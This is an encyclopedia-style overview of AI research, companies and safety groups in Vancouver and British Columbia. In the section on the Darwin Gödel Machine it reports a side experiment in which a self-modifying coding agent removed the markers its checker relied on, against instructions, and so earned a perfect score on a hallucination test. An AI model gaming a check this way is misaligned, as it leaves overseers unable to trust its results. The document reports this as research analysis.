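# Artificial intelligence in Vancouver and British Columbia: research, companies, policy and safety groups

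## What do Vancouver's universities and conferences contribute to AI research?

Vancouver is the largest city in British Columbia, Canada's westernmost province, and the centre of an urban region of close to three million people. Two universities do most of the region's research on artificial intelligence (AI). The University of British Columbia (UBC) is at the city's western edge. Simon Fraser University (SFU) has its main campus in Burnaby, just east of Vancouver, and smaller campuses in downtown Vancouver and Surrey. Some of the largest AI conferences have met in the region. It also has robotics and quantum-computing companies and a small AI safety community that dates mostly from 2024.

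AI safety is research and advocacy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from people losing control of them. Much of this work now concerns foundation models, such as those behind chatbots. These are large models that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks.

Canada funds much of its AI research through a national strategy that began in 2017. CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto, runs the research side with three national institutes, none of them in British Columbia: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Researchers in the province take part mostly as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, a federally funded post that usually comes with an affiliation to one of the three institutes. UBC Computer Science announced three new chairs in *CIFAR selects 3 UBC professors as new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (2026): Hila Gonen, who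 works on trustworthy and multilingual language models; Mathias Lécuyer, who works on privacy and on auditing AI systems; and Serena Wang, who studies how to evaluate AI systems and their long-term effects on society. All three are affiliated with Amii. CIFAR appointed or renewed 42 chairs across the country in that round, and the renewals included two more UBC computer scientists, Danica Sutherland and Jeff Clune.

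### CAIDA and research at UBC

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence Decision-making and Action (CAIDA), UBC's main AI research organisation, is the nearest local counterpart to a national institute. It is a network of professors from other departments rather than a laboratory. CAIDA runs seminars, job fairs and industry days, and represents UBC's AI researchers to CIFAR and similar bodies. Its director, Kevin Leyton-Brown, holds a CIFAR chair through Amii, according to CIFAR's page *Kevin Leyton-Brown*.

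CAIDA's scientific focus is on decisions rather than prediction alone. CAIDA's *AI Systems for Decision-Making* argues that even a perfect predictive model leaves open what to do with its predictions. Its main example is an American sale of radio spectrum. In 2012 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, to move part of the television band to other uses. Even if the regulator could predict exactly which stations would interfere with each other on which channels, it would still have to choose which stations to buy out, at what price, and which channels to assign to the rest.

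The auction offered stations a falling price to go off the air. Before lowering a station's offer, the software had to check that the station, if it refused, could still fit into the smaller band alongside every station that was staying. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves this packing problem quickly in all cases, so researchers used automated methods to design algorithms that were fast on the cases likely to come up. They also simulated the bidders, whose real valuations were secret. CAIDA reports that the auction raised $20 billion from wireless companies, paid broadcasters over $10 billion and took over $7 billion off the national debt. These totals cover the whole auction, so they don't show how much the AI added. The auction closed in 2017 and was more the work of individual CAIDA members and outside partners than a CAIDA project.

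Other decisions involve different levels of autonomy. For example, a doctor can override a diagnostic system, but an autopilot has to act by itself. CAIDA is cautious about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A drone trained this way, for example, would have to crash repeatedly before it learned to fly.

CAIDA launched with over 50 professors, according to ICICS, the UBC institute it belongs to. It listed 83 by April 2024, from 24 departments and other units, and now reports over 100, from 30 units. These figures count affiliations and don't measure how much time members spend on AI, how much money the centre has, or how good the research is. CAIDA's *Researchers Focused on Fundamental Methods in AI* lists 38 people as working mainly on the methods themselves. The other members include a zoologist who uses computer vision to monitor wildlife,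 a law professor who studies AI in policing, and several economists. Some of the growth probably comes from AI spreading into other fields, and some may just come from more people signing up.

CAIDA won a university hiring grant in 2021 to recruit five assistant professors for a programme called AI Methods for Scientific Impact. The stated case for the programme was that UBC's strength in AI methods had stayed at a "steady state" for fifteen years while leading institutions elsewhere expanded. CAIDA reports six hires, with three in computer science, two in statistics and one in mathematics. The last of them, Serena Wang, was due to start in 2026.

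The clearest practical result among recent projects by CAIDA members is a system for sorting cancer pathology reports. The British Columbia Cancer Registry sorts about 90,000 of these reports a year into tumour groups such as breast, lung or lymphoma, and its older rule-based software leaves about 40% of them unclassified. In *ELM*, Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2025) describe a replacement built from language models. Six small models classify each report, three using the opening, where the diagnosis usually appears, and three using the end, where pathologists tend to put their comments. If at least five agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise, or if the answer is one of four groups with a history of errors, a larger model classifies the report by choosing from a short list.

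Registrars labelled 2,058 reports by hand to test the new system. It scored 0.94 on both precision (the share of its assignments to a group that are right) and recall (the share of a group's reports that it finds), averaged across groups, weighted by size. The registry estimated that the old software scored 0.71 and 0.58. Most of the improvement came from the six small models, which reached 0.93 and 0.91 on their own, without the larger model. Skin cancer remained difficult, with a combined score of 0.58.

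The registry now uses the system in its daily work, which puts it ahead of most academic AI projects. But the claimed saving of 900 staff hours a year looks too high. According to the paper, the whole task took 800 to 900 hours and the system removes 60 to 70% of the manual review, so the saving should be roughly 480 to 630 hours. The registry and UBC's Data Science Institute deserve most of the credit for the project. CAIDA is linked to it through one co-author, Raymond Ng, who is a member.

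Leyton-Brown's own recent research is closer to the centre's stated subject. He co-wrote *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to assess whether a language model can be trusted with economic decisions. The team used the economics literature to break rational choice into many small skills, wrote test questions for each, and scored 14 models. A user can weight the skills to suit a particular job and get a report card for it. The scores are of little use now because the models date from early 2024, but the test can be run on newer ones, and *STEER-ME* (2025) applies the approach to microeconomics.

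Some UBC work has lasted because it is mathematics. In 2026 the European conference ECML PKDD honoured a paper by Mark Schmidt and two former trainees, Hamed Karimi and Julie Nutini, for its impact over the past decade, as CAIDA's *Latest News* reports. The 2016 paper concerns gradient descent, the procedure behind most machine learning, which lowers a model's error *f* by repeatedly stepping downhill. Textbook proofs that this converges quickly assumed that *f* is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl, and many error functions aren't. An older and weaker condition, which Boris Polyak published in 1963, is enough:

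½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*)

Here f* is the lowest possible error and μ is a positive constant. The condition means that the slope can be gentle only where the error is already close to its minimum. If the slope also changes at a rate of at most L, each step of size 1/L multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − μ/L. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt showed that the condition is weaker than most of the alternatives then in use, and used it to simplify and extend proofs for several other training methods.

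UBC's computer science department produces a respectable number of papers for a single department, but a small share of the field's total. It had 14 papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, four of them in the top 3.3% of submissions, according to UBC Computer Science (2025). At ICLR 2026, another leading conference, nine of the 5,355 accepted papers came from the department, or about one in 600, according to UBC Computer Science (2026).

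### Responsible AI at SFU

SFU advertises itself as first in British Columbia and fourth in Canada for AI, citing a ranking site. The claim is undated, and such rankings depend on which years and venues are counted, so it is weak evidence for comparing the two universities, and their specific work is more informative.

Nicholas Vincent, an assistant professor at SFU's Burnaby campus, studies how the public can use AI companies' dependence on its data. *Data Leverage* (2020), which Vincent co-wrote before joining SFU, describes the basic tactics. One is the data strike, in which people withhold or delete their data so that a company has less to train on. One person striking alone makes no difference to a large system, so a strike has to involve a group to be effective.

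*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) simulates two groups trying to influence the same model at once. Vincent is a co-author, and the lead author is at the University of Illinois. The researchers trained a language model to predict candidates' occupations from their résumés. Before training, each simulated group planted its own hidden signal in its members' résumés and changed their occupation labels. A group succeeded if the trained model then assigned any résumé carrying its signal to the occupation the group wanted. Some groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone fell to nearly 25% when a second group was active, even though neither was trying to obstruct the other.

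A second experiment used film ratings. The researchers clustered simulated users by taste, formed groups with more similar or less similar members, and had them push chosen films up or down. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were. The experiments did not involve real campaigners, who might notice the clash and talk to each other. The résumé model was BERT, which is small by current standards, and the 75-point fall is a worst case, not an average. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that scattered protests will strengthen one another.

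It arguably makes a better case for organised bargaining, which Vincent has since turned to. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), Vincent and co-authors propose that journalists, researchers and artists form sector-wide bodies to negotiate over the use of their work in AI. They ask AI safety advocates to support this, arguing that it would keep power from concentrating in a few AI companies. This is a position paper, and the claim about safety is untested.

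Wendy Chun's Digital Democracies Institute, also at SFU, approaches similar questions from the humanities. Chun's book *Discriminating Data* (2021) examines homophily, the idea that similar people form ties, which underlies many systems for recommending content and contacts. Chun traces the term to a 1954 study of friendships in housing projects, one of them racially mixed, by the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton. They also coined "heterophily" for the opposite pattern, but later network science largely kept only homophily and treated it as a fact of nature. Chun argues that systems built on this assumption help to produce the segregation they assume. The history is persuasive about where the assumption came from, but it can't show how strongly any particular recommender separates people, which would take the kind of measurement done in Vincent's field. The institute lists a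 talk by Vincent in February 2024.

In March 2025, SFU's Centre for Dialogue was a partner in a Vancouver workshop on how citizens' assemblies could help govern AI. CIFAR and Mila helped fund the workshop, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *All Projects*.

### Local meetings and visiting conferences

Local researchers organise some of the region's AI meetings. UBC and SFU held their first joint AI summit on May 7, 2026, for nearly 250 people from universities, companies and government, according to UBC Computer Science's *Inaugural BC AI Research-to-Adoption Summit a major step forward* (2026). The same month, SFU hosted the Canadian Conference on AI, which had not met in person in Vancouver since the mid-1990s, according to Thomas's *39th Annual Canadian Conference on AI Lands in Vancouver This May* (2026).

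Vancouver is known in the field for hosting NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which is one of the largest yearly gatherings on machine learning. An international committee picks the papers and speakers, and the host city provides the venue. Very little of the research presented there comes from Vancouver.

About 13,000 people came to NeurIPS in Vancouver in December 2019. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, gave one of its best-known talks, on moving deep learning from "System 1" to "System 2", psychologists' terms for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He argued that neural networks had become good at the fast kind, such as recognising a face, but needed the slow kind to cope with situations unlike their training data. He was right about the direction, as the leading large language models have worked through problems step by step before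 answering since late 2024. However, they mostly learned to do this through reinforcement learning, not through the new architectures built around causal variables that Bengio had in mind.

Some researchers missed the talk because Canada refused them visas. In November 2019 BBC News reported refusals for 15 African researchers, out of a group of 44 who planned to attend the workshop of Black in AI, an organisation of Black researchers in the field. Officers often refused visas because they doubted the applicant would leave Canada afterwards. The immigration department responded that officers assess all applications against the same criteria. The figures cover one workshop, so they give no refusal rate for the conference as a whole, but the problem had also come up in 2018, when NeurIPS met in Montreal. The organisers of ICLR had chosen Addis Ababa for their 2020 conference partly because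 of such refusals, but the pandemic forced it online.

The treatment of foreign researchers became an issue again when NeurIPS returned to Vancouver in December 2024, with more than 16,000 people attending in person. In a keynote on December 13, Rosalind Picard, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the story of a Chinese student whom a top university had allegedly expelled for using AI. Her slide quoted the student as saying "Nobody at my school taught us morals or values," with a note at the bottom that most Chinese people she knew were "honest and morally upright". In the question period, an attendee pointed out that this was the only example in the talk that mentioned a nationality, and asked Picard to drop it. Furong Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wrote on X that the choice perpetuated harmful stereotypes about Chinese scholars.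 The fullest account is *Prof. Rosalind Picard apologizes for comments at the 2024 NeurIPS conference*, in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

The NeurIPS board and organising committee responded quickly. In *Our Commitment to Respect, Inclusivity, and Upholding Our Values* (2024), they called the remarks a direct violation of the code of conduct and took responsibility for the incident. They had raised it with Picard and made a statement at the conference's town hall, and they promised to explain the code to future speakers. According to *Dr. Rosalind Picard's Apology to the NeurIPS Community*, Picard apologised on December 14, called the mention of nationality unnecessary and irrelevant, and removed it from the slide. MIT's graduate student union and its association of Chinese students and scholars thought this fell short, and their open letter asking for a revised apology drew 1,166 signatures.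 In a second statement on December 18, published in *NeurIPS: An apology and commitment to moving forward* (2024), Picard wrote that Chinese colleagues and students often face "deliberate ethnic stereotyping" and that she had since spoken with some of them.

The most discussed technical talk of that week came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company. While accepting an award for a 2014 paper on translating with neural networks, he predicted that pre-training as people then knew it would end. Pre-training is the first and largest stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Sutskever argued that it needs both computing power and data, and that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, whose text he compared to a fossil fuel. He named three things that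 might come next: AI agents, synthetic data (text that models generate), and letting models compute for longer before they answer.

By late 2026, all three successors on Sutskever's list are standard, and developers put a large share of their effort into reinforcement learning after pre-training. Many listeners also concluded that pre-training itself had little left to give, and that idea has held up less well. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a co-author of that same 2014 paper, credited much of the improvement to better pre-training. Leading models still start with it, so Sutskever's prediction depends heavily on the qualifier "as we know it".

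UBC researchers have since worked on the stages that come after pre-training, and presented some of that work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Vancouver in July 2025. UBC Computer Science (2025) lists 11 papers at the main conference, including one that used online olympiad problems to train and test language models in mathematics. A workshop paper by Wenlong Deng, Danica Sutherland and colleagues won a best paper award. It studies how to balance trying new approaches with repeating what works in a form of reinforcement learning where a model writes several answers to one problem and learns from those that score above the group's average. Vector Institute's *Vector researchers tackle real-world AI challenges at ICML 2025* (2025) lists 45 papers at the same conference, though Vector draws on several universities and the UBC figure covers one department. Leyton-Brown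 was one of the conference's social chairs, and Evan Shelhamer, also of UBC, co-organised a workshop on models that keep adapting after training.

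## Who in Vancouver works on self-improving AI and on AI risk?

Vancouver's best-known work on self-improving AI comes from Jeff Clune's group at UBC. Self-improving AI changes its own code, design or training to become more capable, including at making further changes. Clune, a computer science professor with a CIFAR chair at the Vector Institute, calls the risks of this technology tremendous and has co-founded a company to build it. UBC also has a student club on AI risk, which started in 2024 and struggled to find professors to work with.

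### Stepping stones and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2019 Clune proposed that researchers could reach general AI through AI-generating algorithms. They would write an algorithm that searches for a network's architecture, the way it learns and the tasks it trains on, instead of designing these parts by hand. Clune now uses "AI-generating algorithms" interchangeably with "self-improving AI".

The idea draws on open-endedness, the study of algorithms that keep producing new and learnable results instead of stopping at one goal. An ordinary search keeps its best solution so far and tries to improve it, which fails when reaching a much better solution requires going through worse ones. For example, a new tool might lower a coding program's score at first and become valuable only after several further changes. An ordinary search would discard the version with the tool, but an open-ended search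 stores it in an archive as a "stepping stone" and can return to it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied this to coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. Jenny Zhang and Shengran Hu of UBC were the joint first authors. Three of the five authors, including Hu, were affiliated with Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real software, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It starts with one simple agent in its archive and repeats these steps:

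1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

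The system improves the agent's scaffold without changing the language model inside it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" to mean the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around a model.

The choice of parent balances quality against novelty. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n children able to edit code gets the weight

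w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50%. The second falls as the agent has more children, so the search doesn't keep returning to the same parent. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Take an archive of three invented agents:

| Agent | Score (α) | Children (n) | Score factor | Novelty factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
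| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 11% |

The system is most likely to pick B as the parent, even though A scores higher, because A already has four children. C solves only a fifth of its tasks, but the system would still pick it about one time in nine.

The original agent solved 20.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed it.

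Zhang and Hu's team also tested the system with parts removed. Without an archive, so that each change built on the latest working agent, it scored only 23.0% on SWE-bench. With the archive, but with the original agent making every change instead of improved ones, it scored 39.0%. Removing the archive therefore lowered the score by 27 points and removing self-improvement lowered it by 11, which suggests that the archive mattered more than self-improvement, the feature the system is known for. A version that always chose the top scorer as parent scored 39.7%. These comparisons are somewhat rough because the full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for either of the first two reduced versions, and the repeat runs the paper describes were on Polyglot.

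The gains also carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%, but on Polyglot they scored 35.6% and 36.8%, respectively.

For safety, the researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and recorded every change to the code. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. The team found no harmful behaviour in the main runs, but a side experiment went less well.

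In that experiment, the researchers set the system to reduce a kind of hallucination in which the model writes out the result of a tool it never ran, such as a passing software test. Their code added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran, so if the model wrote those markers itself, it was faking tool use. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by deleting invented results. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the checker had nothing to detect. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. The experiment used only three tasks, but it is arguably the paper's most useful result for safety, because a full record of changes makes cheating traceable if someone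 reads it.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised a small open-weight model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%, again by changing only the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine looked at one failure at a time before making a change, while the newer system can also compare an agent's record on several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. The model's starting score was already above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final one, so much of the gap between the two systems' scores comes from better language models.

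Zhang has also worked on a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, with Clune among the co-authors. The original system relies on agents getting better at editing themselves as they get better at coding, which wouldn't happen with a skill like writing poetry. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agent also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the earlier system kept fixed. Agents that evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots developed methods such as keeping a memory and tracking their own performance, and these helped when the agents moved on to grading olympiad mathematics. According to the paper, this is not yet self-accelerating improvement. Zhang did the work during an internship at Meta, so this line of research is no longer based only in Vancouver.

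### The AI Scientist

Clune was also a senior author on The AI Scientist, a system that produces entire machine-learning papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, March 2026) describes the system, which was a joint project of Sakana AI, UBC, the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford.

The system first lists research ideas and drops any that look too much like existing papers. It then writes and runs code for the experiments, trying many versions in a branching search and building on the best ones. It writes up the results section by section and adds citations over 20 rounds of literature search. An automated reviewer, also built from language models, scores the finished paper.

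With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as planned. The other two scored below the threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

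UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* overstates the system's independence when it describes the process as happening "all without the assistance of humans". Nobody edited the papers, but the researchers picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose which three papers to submit. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others and at a higher total cost. This is a fair defence of the claim that the AI wrote them, but the filtering also means that one in three is not the system's success rate, which was presumably lower.

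The team found that newer language models wrote better papers, as scored by the team's own automated reviewer. On conference submissions from 2025, the reviewer's balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. But it was much more lenient: it would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, against 17% for the human reviewers. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, so the trend may well be real, but its scores are weak evidence of whether a given paper deserves publication.

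A harder test came in the summer of 2026 with *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

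The agents had proposed directions close to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. The study covered only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had done the work and might have preferred their own approach, but the grades were low enough that this probably didn't decide the outcome. The study identifies weaknesses that agents had in mid-2026, not how long those will last. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test on more papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

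### Clune's case for building self-improving AI

Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence in January 2026, according to *Jeff Clune CV*, and remains a professor at UBC. The company is based in San Francisco and launched publicly in May with $650 million in funding, as Brandom reported in *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026). Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, leads the company and founded it with Clune and six others, according to The Next Web (2026). In July the company, now called Recursive, announced a $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon (2026).

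Clune explained the decision in a May essay, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. His argument rests on three premises: that the benefits of superintelligence outweigh the risks, that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that open-ended methods can help make AI safer. He also co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science*, led by Yoshua Bengio, on managing extreme risks from AI, and advised LawZero, Bengio's AI safety non-profit, in 2025 and 2026.

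Clune expects superintelligence to be able to cure all diseases, create abundance and relieve pressure on the environment. His essay gives no probabilities, so readers can't check how he weighs these gains against a catastrophe. It also mostly compares having superintelligence with not having it, while the practical choice may be between having it sooner and having it later. A delay would preserve most of the benefits, although people who died in the meantime would miss them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned in June 2026 that AI able to design its own successors could arrive before most institutions are prepared. Scientific American reported that the company thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development while safety research catches up.

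Anthropic also says such self-improvement is "not inevitable", but in practice its position is closer to Clune's than this suggests. The company asked for the option of an industrywide pause, although Fortune (2026) reported that it was urging one. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Calls for Coordinated Industry Pause on Frontier AI Development* (2026), it would slow down or stop only if its peers verifiably did so too. So Anthropic and Clune both keep building because others will, but they differ on whether a verifiable agreement could change that. Both also have money at stake, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion.

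Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, another well-funded company could bring it sooner and leave less time for safety work. Clune answers that people who care about safety should be among the builders. That holds only if they make the technology safer by enough to outweigh speeding it up, and Clune doesn't try to show this in the essay.

The claim that open-ended methods can aid safety is the best supported. Clune cites work such as Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates a wide variety of prompts that make a model misbehave, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. But such methods can search for flaws in an ordinary, fixed model, so they support open-ended testing more than building AI that improves itself. The hallucination experiment is also mixed evidence, because the same search found a partial remedy and a way to cheat the test. Clune acknowledges the difficulty and has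 co-written papers on the special risks of open-ended algorithms, which are creative and can surprise their designers.

### UBC AI Safety and related groups

Two undergraduates, Lucy and Josh, founded UBC AI Safety separately from Clune's research. They had attended a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area in May 2024 and noticed that neither UBC nor Vancouver had a visible AI safety community. They describe the club's first academic year in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*.

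They had hoped to get one to three students really excited about the subject. Over 50 people came to the launch event, about 50 took part in the club's programmes, and more than 150 joined its Slack workspace. The main programme was an introduction to technical AI safety, with two hours of reading and discussion a week and a free dinner. It drew 58 applications in the first term, of which the club accepted 32, and 26 applications in the second. A more advanced course in technical skills had 26 applicants for 15 places. About five people came to the regular policy reading group, and six to nine came to a regular general discussion group. UBC AI Safety listed 60 people as going to one of its October socials.

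The effect on careers was less clear. In the first term, participants rated from one to five how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The average was 3.41 at the first session (22 responses) and 3.69 at the last (16 responses), while the median stayed at 3.5. The average may have risen only because less interested participants had left. Josh had expected strong arguments about AI risk to change many students' plans, and took the result as evidence against that. The founders know of roughly seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and they guess that the club influenced at least some of those decisions. Seven out of about 50 would be a good result for a student club, but some of them might have entered the field anyway.

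The club's founders and members also disagreed about its purpose. The founders cared most about extinction and other catastrophes, but they advertised a broad definition of AI safety that included bias, misinformation and deepfakes. Most of the members who joined wanted to talk about these present-day harms, which led to what the founders call a "tug-of-war". The founders later focused the programmes on extreme risks, but were unsure how well members received the change. They advise other organisers to start small and settle the focus before expanding.

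The founders had difficulty reaching professors. They went to networking events, used personal connections and emailed a few academics with a public record in AI safety, but they had little time and found few whose interests clearly matched theirs. UBC's recent CIFAR chairs in trustworthy language models and AI auditing may make this easier for their successors, if the club is willing to work on those topics as well as extinction risk. The founders have since graduated and handed the club over. It was still active in the fall of 2025, when 15 people attended the first meeting of a technical reading group, according to UBC AI Safety's *F2025* page (2025).

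Some of the club's support came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as a priority. The founders looked for fellow organisers at UBC's effective altruism club, among other places. Open Philanthropy, an American funder with close ties to the movement, paid for the programmes, and most of the money went on food. Vancouver also has a citywide effective altruism group and meetups for readers of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, a forum and a blog where people often discuss AI risk. These groups meet for discussion and are not research organisations.

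## What have D-Wave, Sanctuary AI and other local companies shown?

Vancouver's best-known quantum-computing and robotics companies share a founder. Geordie Rose, a physicist who trained at UBC, co-founded D-Wave in 1999. In 2014 he and Suzanne Gildert, who had also worked at D-Wave, co-founded Kindred, a maker of warehouse robots that the British company Ocado bought in 2020. They were also among the founders of Sanctuary AI, which began work on humanoid robots in 2018. D-Wave has published enough detail that several outside physicists have been able to test its main claim. Most of the evidence about Sanctuary comes from the company itself.

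### Quantum annealing

D-Wave built its business on quantum annealing, which steers a quantum device towards a low-energy state that encodes a good solution to a problem. The user first has to write the problem as an energy function:

E(s) = Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Each variable sᵢ is either +1 or −1. The number hᵢ biases sᵢ towards one of these values, with a negative hᵢ favouring +1. The number Jᵢⱼ links sᵢ and sⱼ. If Jᵢⱼ is positive, the energy is lower when the two variables differ, and if it is negative, the energy is lower when they match.

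Suppose a manager has to put Ann, Ben and Cal on the day shift (+1) or the night shift (−1). Ann gets on badly with both of the others, so J is 1 for each of those pairs. Ben and Cal would mildly prefer to be apart, so their J is 0.5. Ann likes working days, so her h is −0.5. With three people and two shifts, somebody has to share, and the energies are:

| Ben and Cal | Energy if Ann works days | Energy if Ann works nights |
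| --- | --- | --- |
| Both on nights | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| Ben on days, Cal on nights | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ben on nights, Cal on days | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Both on days | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The best schedule puts Ann on days and the other two on nights. Anyone can check eight combinations by hand, but 50 variables have more than a quadrillion. An annealer searches for a low energy without listing them:

1. It puts every quantum bit, or qubit, into an equal mix of +1 and −1 by applying a strong control called a transverse field. This is the lowest-energy state while the field dominates, and it is easy to prepare.
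2. It gradually weakens the field and strengthens the h and J terms.
3. When the field is almost gone, it reads each qubit as +1 or −1.
4. It repeats the run many times, and the user keeps the result with the lowest energy.

If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the qubits, they stay in the lowest-energy state and the reading is the best solution. Real machines have noise and imprecise controls, and some problems would need an impractically slow change. An annealer's answers are therefore often good but not guaranteed to be the best.

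Unlike an annealer, a gate-model quantum computer applies a sequence of operations to its qubits, much as an ordinary program does to bits, and could in principle run any quantum algorithm. *Superconducting Qubits*, a 2019 review, said that annealers handle only a restricted set of problems and that ordinary computers could often simulate the kind of energy function available on D-Wave's machines. D-Wave now offers gate-model systems as well.

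The simpler design let D-Wave add qubits quickly. It demonstrated annealing on eight qubits in 2011, in a *Nature* paper whose abstract appears in *Quantum Annealing and Computation* (2013). By 2019 it had machines with about 2,000. *Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (2014) tested a D-Wave machine on random problems against simulated annealing, an ordinary algorithm that imitates slow cooling. It found no evidence of a quantum speedup across the whole set of problems.

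### D-Wave's claim to have beaten classical computers

D-Wave's strongest claim, published in *Science* in March 2025, is about physics rather than optimisation. The company and its partners, including physicists at UBC, simulated spin glasses, which are magnetic systems in which random couplings link the spins. As with the three workers, no arrangement satisfies every pair. The researchers weakened the transverse field within a few billionths of a second, too fast for the system to settle into its lowest energy. They wanted to know what state it would be in instead, particularly how strongly each pair of spins would be correlated.

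*Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* (King, Nocera and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the *Science* paper, describes four arrangements of spins. The largest systems had 324 spins on a square lattice, 432 on a cubic lattice and 567 on a diamond lattice. The fourth arrangement, the biclique, had up to 96 spins in two groups, with every spin in one group linked to every spin in the other.

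For small systems, the team could compute a nearly exact answer on a supercomputer and compare it with the annealer's. The main measure was the correlation error:

ε = √( Σ(cᵢⱼ − c̃ᵢⱼ)² / Σc̃ᵢⱼ² )

Here cᵢⱼ is the correlation the annealer found between spins i and j, and c̃ᵢⱼ is the reference value. The error stayed roughly constant as the square, cubic and diamond systems grew. For systems too large to compute, the team checked that the results followed the scaling laws physicists expect near a phase transition. This is decent evidence that the annealer was still working properly, but it can't confirm each correlation.

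The best-known part of the claim is how much time and electricity a classical computer would need. The reference method, matrix product states, stores a quantum state as a chain of linked tables of numbers. A chain is a poor fit for a two- or three-dimensional lattice, and the tables had to grow exponentially with the area of a cut through the system. Extrapolating from small cases, King and colleagues estimated that the largest problems would take this method millions of years on Frontier, a leading American supercomputer. *Beyond Classical*, D-Wave's March 2025 announcement, gave a figure of nearly one million years and more electricity than the world uses annually. Both estimates apply only to matrix product states. The team also tried other tensor networks and neural networks, but could not get them accurate enough to extrapolate from.

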